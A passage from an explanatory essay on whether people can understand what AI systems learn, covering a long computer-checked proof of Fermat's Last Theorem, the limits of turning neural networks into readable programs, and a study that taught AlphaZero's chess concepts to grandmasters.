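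A proof that a computer can check may also explain very little to a person. In September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and is 13 million lines long, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. The computer-checked proof makes the theorem more certain, but someone who wants to know why the theorem is true would probably learn more from Wiles's proof.

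### Tasks that resist

These successes depend on a precise definition of a correct result. Nobody can define a dog in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that a program recognises every dog in a photograph. A language model could still search for a program that scores well on labelled pictures, but the score would be an estimate from examples, and the program would have all the generalisation problems that a network has.

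The program might not be readable either. If recognising dogs depends on thousands of faint patterns that combine in different ways, a program that does it well has to contain those patterns in some form. It may end up as a list of numbers, much like a network's weights. Judging whether a summary is fair or a joke is funny is even harder, because people disagree about the answers. For such tasks a model can write a short, readable program that calls another neural network, but the hard part of the decision then happens inside that network.

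### Teaching grandmasters

Another approach is to teach people what a network has learned without first turning it into rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

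They looked for concepts as directions in the network's activations, as researchers do with language models. Each direction had to help explain why AlphaZero chose one sequence of moves over the weaker alternatives it had considered. The researchers then kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and use it to play better, and if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones.

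The remaining concepts had no names. To teach them to four leading grandmasters, the researchers chose positions that illustrated each concept and used these as puzzles. In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue attacking near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage.

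After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters were better at finding its choices in positions based on the same concepts. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that departed from usual human principles.

The study is small, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Choosing the same move as AlphaZero doesn't show that a player has the same reason for it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that it is difficult to judge how complete the players' understanding was. Clancey had met a similar difficulty with physicians, who every day followed rules they could not justify.

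Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. AlphaZero can supply as many positions as a teacher needs, along with a strong move for each. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems, will break those solutions into parts small enough for people to follow.
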